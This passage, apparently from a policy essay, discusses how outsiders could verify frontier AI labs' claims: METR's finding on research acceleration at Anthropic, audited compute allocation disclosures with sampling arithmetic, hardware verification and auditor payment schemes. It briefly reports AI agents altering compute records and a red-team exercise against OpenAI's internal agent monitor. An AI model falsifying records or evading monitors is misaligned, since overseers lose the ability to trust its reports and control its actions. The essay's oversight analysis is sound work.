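The difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a doubling as a threshold. In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, progress is "dramatically accelerated" when it is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

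A rival would have some good reasons to believe METR. METR took no payment, and its findings were awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. It had also criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of problems with the sample size and wording of the staff survey behind it. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming its own forecast.

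METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team was not unanimous. One member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that member's work. It also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises their redactions. METR is well funded, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August, but donors can't replace that access.

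Even a rival that trusted METR completely couldn't say with confidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If the best estimate is two, the chance that the true figure is above two is roughly one half, however narrow the range around that estimate. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, while the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate.

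Readers would depend much less on an evaluator's judgement if it answered a simpler question, such as when a model was first used, rather than how much AI is speeding up research. METR published the dates when Anthropic's internal models became available to most employees, without revealing how Anthropic trained them. Suppose a norm required 90 days between a model's completion and its first use on a successor. An evaluator could report both dates without revealing the developer's methods, though it would still need access to project records to confirm the date of first use.

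When an assessment has to rely on judgement, a second reader could help. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Companies planning a merger already let a "clean team" of outside advisers study the other side's sensitive figures and pass on only conclusions. Lab B could appoint an expert to read the unredacted evidence on Lab A, under a duty not to pass on the details. Lab A would have to accept the expert, which might be the hardest part.

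An outside reviewer won't help much if the science isn't ready. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI and researchers have no settled way to measure it. If the evidence stays private, other scientists can't improve the methods either. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

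### Accounting for compute

The check that Anthropic dropped would help a pacing agreement most. Compute allocation disclosures are regular reports of how a company divides its compute among research, safety work and serving customers. Researchers who propose them argue that hidden compute undermines almost any pacing rule. A lab with uncounted chips could exceed a limit on training runs, or set AI agents to work on a successor while it was supposed to be waiting. The same disclosures could therefore help enforce several rules.

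The process starts with the log kept by the software that assigns jobs to chips, which already records who launched each job, which chips it used and for how long. The logged chip-hours plus idle chip-hours should equal the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. A lab with 230,000 chips has about 500 million chip-hours in a quarter, and if its log covers only 450 million, it has to explain the rest.

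Staff or software then classify each job under published definitions. Many jobs are easy to classify, but a model that answers customers may also generate training data for its successor, and an AI agent doing research can use the chips in much the same way as an agent working for a customer. Westover and Sheffield's definition of capabilities research would help here.

Next the company publishes totals for each category, along with the definitions and any changes to them. If competition lawyers object to publishing recent figures for a named company, an auditor could publish only whether the company stayed within its limit.

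This differs from the figures companies already publish about themselves because it is audited. An auditor compares the list of chips with purchase and rental records, checks that the logged hours add up, and reclassifies a random sample of jobs without looking at the company's labels.

Suppose Lab A used 140 million chip-hours for research, against a limit of 100 million, and reported the extra 40 million as customer use. If it reported 400 million customer chip-hours in total, one in ten would be mislabelled. An auditor who traced 30 randomly chosen customer chip-hours to their jobs would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that belonged to research. One wrong label could be a mistake, so the auditor would need to estimate how many there are. With a sample of 1,000 chip-hours, the auditor could estimate the hidden research at roughly 33 to 47 million chip-hours, which is enough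 to show that Lab A broke the limit by a wide margin.

This assumes that the auditor can always tell research from customer work. If the auditor mistakes 5 per cent of customer work for research, an honest lab with 400 million customer hours would appear to have hidden 20 million hours of research. Clearer definitions would fix that, but a larger sample wouldn't.

The researchers who propose these disclosures estimate that robust auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. Whether that is good enough depends on which total the percentage applies to. If it applies to all of Lab A's compute, the error is 30 million chip-hours, three quarters of the overrun. If it applies to the research limit, the error is only 6 million, and the overrun would be plain. An error of six percentage points would also be at least as large as some of the numbers that outsiders most want to check. For example,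 Anthropic put the safety share of its research compute at 6 per cent, but with that error the true share could be anything from zero to 12 per cent.

An audit covers only the chips on its list, which may be incomplete because developers rent from many suppliers. It also relies on records that the company keeps, and on auditors who understand what each computing job is for. AI agents can make those records less reliable by altering them, as some did in the Hugging Face case. The audit still has value because a company would have to mislead the auditor in several places at once, and staff could expose each additional false record.

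### What needs new hardware

Baker, Kulp and colleagues have studied a harder version of this problem, in which governments that distrust each other want to verify an agreement on AI. They describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They think the six together could eventually give states strong assurance, but many of the devices don't exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined opponent.

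*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, similarly concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Inspectors can already count chips, read logs and interview staff if the owners let them in.

The new hardware would mainly let inspectors check a developer's declared computations while learning less about them. In one type of design, a device keeps an encrypted record of the data moving between chips. An inspector picks a short stretch of the record at random, and a sealed computer that both sides trust repeats the calculation. If the result matches what the developer declared, the computer reports a pass and reveals nothing else. Engineers would still have to show that the device records all the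 data without leaking any, and that small rounding differences between chips don't cause false alarms.

The methods available now work by giving inspectors more access, which raises a problem familiar from arms control, that inspections can reveal too much. Developers can handle this more easily than states because the auditor doesn't work for the rival and can be bound by a contract that a court will enforce.

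### Audits by promise and by law

The Accord's deadline covers only hiring an auditor, so a company could meet it and still wait many months for the first report.

Auditors should still be good at some checks that outsiders can't do at all. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on about 133 million contractor chats, over a period that lasted until April 2026 and that The Next Web puts at eleven months. An auditor who asked to see the filter's records for every group of users could probably have found the gap much sooner. Insiders can also test whether a control works, which is harder than checking whether it is on. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it as it existed up to 21 July.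 OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

How auditors are paid is more worrying. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

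AI developers could copy this by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors to companies. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators support this approach, since they rule out holding shares in the company and depending on it financially. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment, but its eleven weeks at one company took two and a half people, and it would struggle to audit a whole industry for free.

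Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer will find it harder to cancel a legally required audit than a voluntary assessment. But a breach that begins just after one annual audit could go unnoticed until the next, and in the first deterrence example, detection after four quarters came too late to deter a breach, even when it was certain. Making audits unpredictable would help more than adding visits. If an auditor had a 25 per cent chance of arriving in any given quarter, however recent the last visit, the company would still face one audit a year on average. Provided the auditor recognised the breach and told the other labs, that 25 per cent chance would exceed the 22 per cent chance of detection needed in the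 same example.
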